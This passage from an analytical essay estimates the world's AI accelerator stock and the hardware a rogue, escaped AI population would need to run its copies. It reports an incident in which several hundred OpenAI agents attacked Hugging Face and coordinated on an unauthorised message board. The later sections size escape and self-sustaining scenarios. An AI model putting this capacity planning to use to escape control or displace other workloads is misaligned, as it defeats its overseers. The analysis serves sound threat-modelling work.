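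Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, and it uses many of them to choose the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory had about half of the 1.7 million and adds a small amount of rented capacity.

Google and Meta account for much of the capacity that the leading laboratories did not use. About 1.8 million of Google's running H100-equivalents and 0.8 million of Meta's went to other internal work or to cloud customers (including, in Google's case, Anthropic). Much of the rest went to smaller AI developers, Chinese companies, businesses running open models, and systems for images, speech, biology and robotics.

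### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has begun to buy accelerators as well as rent them, so TPUs can no longer all be counted as Google's. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI infers from Broadcom's comments that about one gigawatt would arrive during 2026. At roughly 1,700 watts per chip, that is about 600,000 TPUs, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

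In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's older data centre, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which are now counted as used by Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI, though SpaceX still owns them. Epoch AI estimates that by the middle of the year SpaceXAI had the use of about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

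Google, the world's largest owner of AI accelerators, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. The rent would then be about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, compared with about $1.30 to $1.60 on three-year contracts in August 2025.

Epoch AI attributes the tight market mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose computing power has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold during 2025, from 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million, while the world's sold stock tripled.

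OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, enough for roughly another fourfold increase in computing power.

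At the end of 2025 the two companies together used 2.9 million H100-equivalents, about 18% of the operational stock. A fourfold increase would give them 11.7 million by the end of 2026. The 2.5-fold sales path, with a one-quarter delay, implies that 42 million would then be running, of which the two companies would use about 28%. Their share cannot keep rising at that pace for many years, because each gain leaves less capacity to take from other users. Their growth would eventually depend on how fast the world makes new accelerators.

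## How many accelerators one copy needs

Even the smallest population needs enough hardware to hold one instance of the model, so an estimate of the footprint starts there. The average hardware per copy is usually much lower, because many copies share each instance.

### The smallest hardware that holds an instance

A model's weights, which engineers also call parameters, need this much memory:

**memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight**

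Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its developer, Mistral (2026), publishes its size, 1.05 trillion weights. At eight bits (one byte) per weight, the file is 1.05 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the file would fill 13.1 of them, and an operator needs 14.

With weights stored in four bits, the model's file is about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, and would take eight H100s. Storing all the weights in four bits should halve the file to 525 gigabytes, which would fit on seven, but the 4-bit file probably keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s, which count as about ten H100-equivalents.

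Operators usually work with whole servers of eight accelerators. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that every example in the model's documentation uses eight. Mistral's recommendations for the previous version, which has 675 billion weights, match the memory arithmetic. A server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 8-bit file but plenty for the 4-bit one, and Mistral recommends the 4-bit version for H100 servers. It recommends the 8-bit version for H200 or B200 servers, which have more memory.

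The last two rows of this table use assumed model sizes because the developers of closed frontier models don't publish them. Kimi K3 is the larger successor to the Kimi K2.6 described earlier. The figures cover only the weights and leave out the extra space that 4-bit files seem to need.

| Model | Weights | Size at 8 bits | H100s needed | Size at 4 bits | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
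| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1.05 TB | 14 | 0.53 TB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 35 | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| Closed model, smaller guess | 5 trillion | 5 TB | 63 | 2.5 TB | 32 |
| Closed model, larger guess | 10 trillion | 10 TB | 125 | 5 TB | 63 |

Even the largest of these would fit in one rack of 72 B300s, which has 20 terabytes of memory.

An instance also needs memory for the private record the model keeps of each conversation. Fourteen H100s have 70 gigabytes left after loading Mistral Large 4 at eight bits. The number of conversations that fit depends on the model's design. Kimi K2.6's record takes about 31 kilobytes per token, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier. At that rate, a conversation of 88,000 tokens would need 2.7 gigabytes, and about 25 would fit.

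The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has made the record far smaller. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents this as a way to run long-lived agents cheaply. A summary of the report on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean programmers' forum, puts the record at 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the previous version's. With records that small, nearly 900 conversations of the same length could fit into the 70 gigabytes.

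### Operations per token

The memory calculation shows whether a model can run. Estimating how many copies can share the hardware starts with the amount of arithmetic the model does for each token.

Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights among many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few experts for each token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four at a time, plus one that is always on, so only 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion weights are active for any one token. Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 104 billion operations per token.

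An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 104 billion operations per token, it could generate at most about 19,000 tokens a second. At that rate, one H100 would support about 950 agents writing 20 tokens a second each, and each agent would need about 0.001 of an H100.

No real system comes close to that.

### Why real throughput is much lower

The first obstacle is memory bandwidth. A weight stored in one byte needs only two operations per token, but an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip has to use each weight for about 295 tokens per read, which requires a large batch.

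Large enough batches are hard to assemble for mixture-of-experts models. If each token uses four of 128 experts, an average expert handles one token in 32, so the batch would need about 9,400 conversations to give each expert, on average, the 295 tokens it needs. The problem is much smaller when a model reads a document, because it can process thousands of input tokens in one pass, whereas it writes only one token at a time in each conversation.

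The second obstacle is the amount of text that agents re-read, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra measured for SemiAnalysis in *AgentX* (2026). They recorded 393 sessions of the firm's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They removed the content but kept the timing and the amount of repeated text, then replayed the sessions on different accelerators, varying how many ran at once.

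In the tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 tokens of output. Each time an agent acts, it sends the model its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps, so the input grows while each new step stays short. If the hardware had to process all that input from scratch, it would handle 214 tokens for every token written, and the ceiling for Mistral Large 4 would fall from 19,000 written tokens a second to about 90.

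Operators avoid most of this work by keeping each conversation's record in memory between requests. More than 95% of the input in these sessions was text the model had already processed. The remaining 5% comes to about 4,400 new tokens per request, or roughly 11 for each token written. That limits output to about 1,600 tokens a second.

The third obstacle is that the records take up memory. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on B300s (apparently one server of eight) with 384 sessions at once. The fast memory had room for records of about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per session, and 91% of the input came from those records. A B200 server has about 30% less memory, but the weights take up the same amount, so it had room for only 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions on the B200s, 73% of the input came from fast memory and nearly 20% from slower, ordinary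 memory.

The last factor that lowers output is idle time. Requests arrive unevenly, so an operator who wants to answer quickly at busy times must have spare capacity at quiet ones. Epoch AI assumes that accelerators doing inference achieve 5 to 30% of their peak operations, based partly on its own estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. AI 2027 assumed 10% for OpenAI's public services in 2024. These percentages cover memory delays as well as quiet periods. For a model with 52 billion active weights, Epoch AI's range lowers the ceiling of 1,600 written tokens a second per H100-equivalent to between 80 and 490.

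A rogue AI might leave its accelerators idle less than a commercial service does. It has no customers to keep waiting, so it could queue its own work and run the accelerators at all hours. But it would need engineering skill and well-connected hardware to match what professional operators achieve.

### Throughput in practice

Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for GPT-5 allow a rough check. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, and message counts to estimate that GPT-5 generated about 20 trillion tokens a day. Dividing the two gives roughly 480 tokens a second per H100-equivalent.

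That figure is at the top of the range calculated above, even though GPT-5 is probably larger than Mistral Large 4. It may be this high partly because most of the traffic was chat, which involves much less re-reading than agent work. Epoch AI also guessed the average message length (4,000 tokens), so the check is only accurate to within a factor of a few.

Benchmarks from 2026 use agent traffic, but their headline numbers are easy to misread. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, which reproduces SemiAnalysis' results, reports that one B300 running Kimi K3 handled 6,083 tokens a second when each user received 50 tokens a second. Dividing 6,083 by 50 suggests that about 122 agents could share one chip.

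They almost certainly could not, because a server of eight B300s would then have to hold about 970 agents. At 88,000 tokens each, their records would total 86 million tokens, twice what the B300s could hold in the DeepSeek test. The 6,083 figure probably includes all the input, even the parts the model did not have to process again. Another benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, explicitly counts throughput this way.

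The throughput should be compared with all the tokens an agent reads and writes. At 50 tokens a second, writing 413 tokens takes about eight seconds. A full cycle takes about 11 seconds, including one second for the agent's tools to run (about the median delay in Artificial Analysis' data) and an assumed two seconds for the model to start answering. The agent uses about 88,400 tokens per cycle, or 7,800 a second, so it would need 1.3 B300s, which is 3.3 H100-equivalents.

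This estimate is probably too high because it uses the median request. The 90th percentile is about five times the median for output length but only three times for input length. An average agent therefore reads fewer tokens for each one it writes than in the median request, and spends more of its time writing.

### How speed changes the footprint

The footprint of the same model on the same chips varies greatly with speed. For Kimi K3, Morph lists 2,075 tokens a second per B300 when each user receives 150 tokens a second, about a third of the throughput when each receives 50. The agent also gets through the 88,400 tokens in each cycle faster, in under six seconds. Its footprint would be about 19 H100-equivalents, nearly six times as large as at 50 tokens a second, though it would work only twice as fast.

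SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows a similar pattern on Nvidia's GB200 racks. From the slowest to the fastest of three speeds, the number of conversations served at once falls from about 192 to 6, and the cost per million tokens rises from 1 cent to 12 cents.

AI 2027 calculated two extremes for a model of 10 trillion weights on a specialised inference chip that it forecast for 2027. Chips equal to 100,000 H100s in operations per second could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, using 0.23 H100-equivalents per copy. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, using 100 per copy. The scenario itself assumes 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3 per copy.

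An estimate of the footprint therefore needs a stated speed. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) lists the three speeds that Artificial Analysis set for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 20 tokens a second for background work, 60 for a programmer working alongside the agent, and 180 for a fast mode. The middle estimate below uses 60.

### Low, middle and high footprints

The **low** value comes from the DeepSeek V4 Pro test. Eight B300s, equivalent to about 20 H100s, ran 384 sessions at once, or 0.05 H100-equivalents per session. The 196 sessions on B200s used 0.10 each. The benchmark kept the sessions' original timing, which presumably includes the time staff spent reading and thinking before their next instruction. Copies that worked without pauses would need more.

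The **middle** value comes from the formula, because no public test covers a closed model. It assumes 150 billion active weights, which is within the 50 billion to 300 billion that Epoch AI guessed for GPT-5. It is also about what a model of five trillion weights would have if it activated the same proportion as DeepSeek V4 Pro (3%). The calculation then runs as follows:

- Each request involves 4,400 new tokens of input and 413 of output, or about 4,800 in all.
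- At two operations per active weight, these tokens need about 1.4 quadrillion operations.
- A request takes ten seconds: seven to write at 60 tokens a second, one for tools and two for the model to start answering.
- The copy therefore needs about 140 trillion operations a second, or 7% of an H100's peak.
- If the hardware achieves 15% of its peak, the copy takes up 0.5 of an H100.

The **high** value is 5 H100-equivalents. Kimi K3 needs 3.3 at 50 tokens a second, and a closed model of five trillion weights would be 1.8 times as large, which raises the footprint to about 6. Rounding down to 5 allows slightly for the bias from using the median request.

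| Footprint | H100e per copy | Copies per 100 H100e | Model | How the copies work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 2,000 | 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion active | Large batches on B300s, with the pauses of real office sessions |
| Middle | 0.5 | 200 | About 5 trillion weights, 150 billion active | Non-stop at 60 tokens a second, on hardware at 15% of peak |
| High | 5 | 20 | About 5 trillion weights | Non-stop at 50 tokens a second, with Kimi K3's measured efficiency |

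The middle and high values assume similar models and speeds but differ tenfold. This may be partly because software for a new model starts out inefficient. Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3 ran very badly on B200s until recently because one of the main methods for speeding up output did not work with the way the model was divided among chips. The formula may also overestimate performance, because it assumes that the 85% of peak performance it subtracts already covers any slowdown from reading old text from memory.

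Prices give another rough upper limit on the hardware one agent uses. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input to Mistral Large 4, $0.07 per million for input the model has already processed, and $2.10 per million for output. At these prices, the median agent request would cost about one cent, with 60% going to already processed input and 9% to output. An agent making one such request every ten seconds would spend about $3.50 an hour. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour to own and run. Unless Mistral is selling at a loss, each agent therefore uses at most the equivalent of three H100s. The limit is somewhat higher on newer chips, which are cheaper per H100-equivalent.

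For Mistral Large 4's 52 billion active weights, the formula gives a footprint of 0.17, well below the limit. The price rules out a footprint of 10 or 20 for a model of this size at ordinary speeds, but it is consistent with both 0.1 and 1.

These averages hold only when enough copies share each instance. A model with five trillion weights, stored at four bits each, needs at least 32 H100s even to run a single copy. If only ten copies were running, each would need at least 3.2 H100s, even where the table gives a lower figure. The minimum no longer matters with thousands of copies on well-filled instances.

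The low value also depends on how H100-equivalents are measured, because memory was the limit in that test. Eight B300s have as much memory as about 28 H100s, so each session would use 0.07 H100-equivalents by memory capacity.

### How much depends on the unknown size

Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5's active weights spans a factor of six, as does its range for how fully the hardware is used. The table shows how the middle estimate changes when each one varies and everything else is held constant.

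| Active weights | 30% of peak | 15% of peak | 5% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 150 billion | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 300 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

If developers published their models' sizes, the range in this table would shrink from 36-fold to sixfold. The full range from 0.05 to 5 would shrink less, because speed, pauses and the length of the agents' records would still be unknown.

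The total number of weights is also unknown. It determines the least hardware that can run an instance, but it affects the footprint only indirectly, through the memory left over for records. Quilici and colleagues say, without giving a source, that Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights put it in the same range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5. If they are right, the assumed five to ten trillion is too high for those models, and the smallest instance would need 18 H100s at four bits instead of 32 to 63.

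AI 2027 forecasts a model with 10 trillion "dense-equivalent" weights in early 2027. Such a model takes as much computation to run as one that uses all 10 trillion weights for every token. It would need 20 trillion operations per token, about 190 times as many as Mistral Large 4, and the formula would give each copy a footprint of more than 30 accelerators. The open models of 2026 activate only 3 to 5% of their weights for each token, so published information about them gives no reason to expect a closed model with 10 trillion total weights to need that much computation.

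### Falling costs and growing models

Models now need fewer operations per token, even though they have grown. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek's main model grew from 685 billion weights in V3.2 to 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro. But when working with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs only 27% of V3.2's operations and 10% of its memory for records. The minimum hardware needed to hold the model therefore more than doubled, but the hardware needed per copy probably fell for long tasks.

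In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which has about 550 billion weights, and announced that it would answer all requests for V4 Pro with the smaller model. V4.1 Flash has a third as many weights as V4 Pro and a quarter as many active weights. DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on quality, cost and speed in several tests, but PyTorchKR notes that the company did not publish the data.

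Better software has also cut running costs quickly. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) claim a hundredfold improvement in running DeepSeek V4 in 26 days. The gain was so large mainly because the early software was poor, and an operator could not expect to repeat it. Still, a benchmark from a model's first weeks can considerably overstate how many accelerators a copy needs, which is a reason to treat the Kimi K3 result as a high estimate.

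New chips can also reduce the number of H100-equivalents a copy needs. SemiAnalysis found that B300 racks delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput of B200 racks on DeepSeek V4 Pro because they have more memory, although both chips count as the same number of H100-equivalents. Nvidia claims, based on its own measurement, that its Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt than B300 racks on agent traffic at 160 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis has not yet reviewed that measurement. Rubin has only 3.8 times the B300's operations per second, so if the claim holds, copies running at 160 tokens a second would need far fewer H100-equivalents on Rubin.

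Other changes increase the footprint. The Information reported that DeepSeek is training a model with two trillion weights and plans one with eight trillion, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix in *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro May Have 2 Trillion Parameters* (2026). Kimi grew from about one trillion weights in K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in K3. Agents also work with far more text than chatbots did. The benchmark that SemiAnalysis used before AgentX had 8,000 input tokens per request, less than a tenth of the new median.

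The number of accelerators one copy needs is almost certainly falling for a fixed level of ability, since V4.1 Flash can now do the same work as V4 Pro. For the most capable model at any given time, the direction is unclear. AI 2027 forecasts that efficiency will improve enormously during 2027 and that the best model will shrink from 10 trillion dense-equivalent weights to two trillion. In the same forecast, each copy's needs still rise slightly, from 1.3 to 1.7 H100-equivalents, because the company uses much of the efficiency gain to run its copies faster.

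An AI that escaped with a single set of weights could adopt better software as soon as others published it and might get newer chips, but it could not make its model smaller without further training. The number of accelerators each copy needs would therefore fall more slowly than it would for companies' newest models of the same ability.

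## From one copy to a population, and its share of the stock

Given estimates of one copy's footprint and the world's stock of accelerators, the share a population would need depends on the number of copies. A sensible number to assume depends on what the copies would be doing.

### How large a population matters

Several hundred agents can already attack a company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

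At the middle footprint of 0.5 H100-equivalents, 1,200 copies need 600 H100-equivalents, or about 30 servers of eight B200s. At the high footprint they need 6,000, about 0.3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The incident doesn't show that such a group could support itself, because the agents started out on hardware OpenAI was paying for.

A population of 30,000 is closer to the workforce of a large organisation. Copies can work all 168 hours of the week, so 30,000 of them would put in as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees working about 40 hours each. At the middle footprint they would need 15,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.3% of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. They could work on thousands of software projects or intrusions at once, but they couldn't train a frontier model on the hardware they ran on.

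The rogue-replication scenario has a population of a million copies early in 2027. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading AI company will have roughly as many at the end of that year, but those copies would think 50 times as fast as a person and be far better researchers than any human. A million copies of a 2026 model would work as many hours as about 4.2 million full-time employees, but their skills would be uneven and they would often fail at long tasks.

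The abstract of *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) gives the largest of these reference points, "tens of millions" of digital workers, and adds that they could do only a narrow set of tasks. A digital worker here is an amount of output equal to one person's working day rather than a copy, and converting one into the other takes some care.

### How Epoch AI counted digital workers

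The three Epoch AI researchers divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day. They estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways.

One estimate started from hardware. Epoch AI thought OpenAI was using 480,000 H100-equivalents, 44% of the company's total, to run models. At realistic speeds, that hardware could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. Given the researchers' range for GPT-5's size, that gives somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

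The other estimate, based on usage, gave the 20 trillion tokens a day mentioned earlier. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so the researchers expected about 4 billion a day by September, each of 4,000 tokens. They added 25% for customers who use the models through their own software. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models were processing 980 trillion tokens a month at the time, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

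The harder question is how many tokens make up a day of human work. The researchers tried two answers:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A working day is then 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the answer is 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

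Their combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The conversion rate between human and machine tokens is the weakest step. It varies by task. In Epoch AI's example, translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use in thinking. METR's tasks are a better guide than thinking speed because they measure finished work, but they cover only software, and a token count means little for a task the model can't finish. The median of 7 million is almost exactly in the middle of METR's range on a multiplicative scale, so the thinking-speed method seems to have widened the interval without moving the centre much.

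The 7 million figure also conflicts with the "tens of millions" in the abstract and with a comparison in the article itself, which uses an older method based on the human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's hardware matches about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. Both "500 times" and "tens of millions" would fit a median of about 50 million, so they may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. The published working supports the 7 million figure.

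Converting digital workers into copies takes two adjustments. First, each worker does one eight-hour shift, so 7 million workers amount to about 2.3 million people working at any moment. Second, a copy writes faster than a person thinks. In the middle case described earlier, a copy writes 413 tokens every ten seconds, or about 3.6 million a day. That equals the output of 15 people by the thinking-speed method and 0.4 to 4.5 people by METR's method.

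OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could run about 960,000 copies at the middle footprint. By these conversions, those copies would do the work of 400,000 to 14 million people, a range that includes Epoch AI's median. The comparison isn't a fully independent check, because the middle footprint is based on Epoch AI's guesses about GPT-5's size and about how fully operators use their hardware.

### Why other estimates disagree

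Several other writers have made the same kind of calculation. Their answers range from a few million to many billions, and some match only by coincidence.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses model prices to estimate how much hardware it takes to do human work. In METR's study, work that cost $80 in model fees matched about 13 hours of human labour, so a model did an hour's worth of human work for about $6. That is roughly half the price of renting an H100 for an hour from Amazon. At half an H100-hour per human hour, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. The method counts only tasks that models already solve. It probably overstates the hardware needed, because model fees include the seller's profit.

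The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the world's accelerators could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. It assumes that a server of eight accelerators delivers 1,500 tokens a second after allowing for quiet periods, and that each digital employee writes 100 tokens a second, so a server supports 15 of them. It also assumes a world stock equal to 6 million H200s, with 60% of it running models. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so this stock is less than a third of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. Using 16 million operational H100-equivalents instead would raise the estimate to 18 million.

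The same author also calculated how many employees the world's AI revenue of $90 billion a year could pay for. At the prices of leading closed models, it would pay for 5 million to 11 million. At DeepSeek V3.2's price, it would pay for about 310 million, though the author judged that model too weak for the job. The choice of model therefore changes the answer by a factor of 30 to 60.

The newest estimate is much larger because it includes expected future production. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many GB300s (B300s mounted in racks) could be built with the high-bandwidth memory expected to ship from 2025 to 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each could run. It concludes that today's best models, running without a break, could supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing by 4.2 (a 168-hour week over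 a 40-hour one) gives 33 million to 167 million copies. With DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion.

If the world's makers sell about 90 million H100-equivalents over those three years, as projected above, Li and Bye's results imply that their best models need about 0.5 to 2.7 H100-equivalents per copy and that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 0.05. These values fall within the earlier range of 0.05 to 5. The DeepSeek figure matches the low end, but this is weaker support for the range than it seems, because both numbers come from benchmarks of the same model on similar chips.

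The table puts the estimates side by side. The footprints in it are calculated from each source's own numbers, apart from Li and Bye's.

| Estimate | Hardware assumed, in H100e | H100e per worker or copy | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI only | 0.48 million | 0.07 per worker | 7 million workers |
| caseymilkweed, world | 4 million | 0.5 per worker | 8 million workers |
| 01.me, world | 3.6 million | 0.5 per worker | 6.8 million workers |
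| Li and Bye, best models | about 90 million | 0.5–2.7 per copy | 33–167 million copies |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 90 million | 0.05 per copy | 1.9 billion copies |

The first three results are all 7 or 8 million because two differences in their assumptions cancel. Epoch AI counted only part of one company's hardware, about an eighth as much as the other two estimates, which cover the world. But it also assumed about a seventh as much hardware per worker.

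Barclays analysts went higher still, estimating that the industry could support between 1.5 billion and 22 billion agents in the following year, according to *Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?*, an Investing.com article from the period when OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were current. They expected most agents to run on cheaper models, which they thought could serve 15 times more users. Numbers this large make sense if an agent is a service that a customer uses occasionally, but they would be far too high for agents that run continuously, as a rogue AI's presumably would.

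### The share of the stock

For the share calculation, a copy is one agent working continuously. Take 30,000 copies at the middle footprint:

**30,000 copies × 0.5 H100e = 15,000 H100e**

**15,000 ÷ 16 million = 0.09%**

The 16 million is the operational stock at the end of 2025, assuming chips take one quarter to start running. Under the projection described earlier, the operational stock would be about 42 million by the end of 2026, and the same population would take up 0.04% of it. The table shows the same calculation for four populations and the three footprints.

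| Copies | 2025, low (0.05) | 2025, middle (0.5) | 2025, high (5) | 2026, low (0.05) | 2026, middle (0.5) | 2026, high (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 3.1% | 31% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 10 million | 3.1% | 31% | over 100% | 1.2% | 12% | over 100% |

Up to 30,000 copies, the share stays below 1% in every column, so the uncertainty about the footprint hardly matters. But a million copies could need anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly a third of all the accelerators running at the end of 2025, depending on the footprint.

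Ten million copies at the high footprint would need 50 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had in operation on either date. If all the accelerators in operation at the end of 2025 had run only these copies, they could have supported at most 3.2 million at the high footprint, 32 million at the middle one or 320 million at the low one. Those accelerators were already in use for other work, so a rogue population would have had to displace some of it.

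A million copies at the middle footprint would need 500,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all that xAI owned at the end of 2025. Ten million copies would need 5 million, as many as Google owned. The million copies would need only a small share of the world's stock, but few companies could supply that many accelerators.

With a two-quarter delay between sale and operation, the end-2025 shares would all be a third higher and the 2026 shares about a quarter higher.

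The low column is less reliable for small populations. A thousand copies at 0.05 H100-equivalents each would have 50 in total, or about two and a half servers of eight B300s. That is enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model the low value is based on, but would fit only one or two instances of a five-trillion-weight model, with little memory left for the copies' records.

### AI 2027's million copies

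AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 gives a much smaller share for a million copies than the high column does, although its copies are far faster. The calculation behind the headline runs as follows:

- The world's stock reaches 100 million H100-equivalents.
- The leading company uses an average of 15 million of them in the last quarter.
- It spends 6% of that on running AI researchers, which is 0.9 million. The forecast rounds this to 1 million.
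- One million H100-equivalents is 1% of the world's stock.

Each copy therefore takes up about one H100-equivalent, twice the middle footprint, which is remarkably little given its speed. AI 2027 equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, or about 670 tokens, while the middle footprint assumes only 60 tokens a second.

The forecast's detailed table gives lower figures than its headline. For the last quarter of 2027, the table has 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second, or about 260 million tokens a second in total. The headline's million copies, each writing 500 words a second, would write about 670 million tokens a second, 2.6 times as much from the same hardware. On the table's figures, each copy uses about 1.7 H100-equivalents, so a million copies would need 1.7% of the stock.

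The share is this low only because the forecast expects a specialised inference chip and a smaller model in 2027. It would be far higher with the open models and Nvidia chips of 2026. Morph's benchmark results for Kimi K3 imply that each copy needs about 19 H100-equivalents to run at 150 tokens a second, which is less than a quarter of the headline speed. A million copies at that speed would need 19 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole operational stock at the end of 2025 and about 45% of the stock projected for the end of 2026.

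AI 2027 assumed that each copy works with an average of 20,000 tokens of text, while the median request in SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions had 88,000. But it also assumed that each copy's private record of those 20,000 tokens takes 25 gigabytes, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from 2026, needs only 2.7 gigabytes for 88,000 tokens. The forecast therefore allowed about nine times as much memory per copy as Kimi K2.6 would use, even with the longer text.

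The 6% also covers only running the AI researchers. In the same quarter the forecast gives 35% of the company's hardware to their experiments, 22% to generating training data and 20% to training runs. With the 6%, these uses total 83% of the company's 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 million, which is 12% of the world's stock. A rogue population would need something like that share to improve itself at the pace in the forecast, but only the 1% to keep running.

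### A ten-millionth of the world's chips

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, estimates that one copy needs roughly a ten-millionth of the world's AI chips. The scenario's fictional company has about 15% of the world's computing power and could run something like a million copies. That works out to one part in 6.7 million per copy, which he rounded.

A ten-millionth of the world's stock was 1.6 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when 16 million were running, and would be 4.2 at the end of 2026, when 42 million are projected. Both figures lie between the middle and high footprints, so the remark is reasonable as an average, though on the cautious side. At the middle footprint, one copy would need about a 32-millionth of the 2025 stock.

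The remark is also cautious by the forecast's own numbers. The forecast projects that in early 2027 the company will have 7 million H100-equivalents and each copy will use 1.3. If the company used all its hardware to run copies, it could run more than 5 million, each using about a 35-millionth of the world's chips.

However, a ten-millionth of the stock is too small as a minimum. Kokotajlo used it to judge how big a server has to be to hold a copy, and such a server has to hold a whole instance. For models between the size of Kimi K3 and the larger guess of 10 trillion weights, the weights alone need 18 to 63 H100s at four bits. That is one to four millionths of the end-2025 stock, or 11 to 39 times Kokotajlo's figure. A server of eight B300s has enough memory for Kimi K3 at four bits, and by October 2025 Nvidia had sold enough B300s to fill more than 100,000 such servers, though many went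 into racks instead. Kokotajlo is still right on the broader point that a great many machines in the world could hold a copy.

### More copies or faster ones

The number of copies alone doesn't show how much work a population can do, because faster copies need more hardware each. Suppose a rogue AI has 100,000 H100-equivalents and runs a model like Kimi K3. At 50 tokens a second, each copy needs 3.3 H100-equivalents, so the AI could run about 30,000 copies. At 150 tokens a second, each copy needs about 19, so it could run about 5,300.

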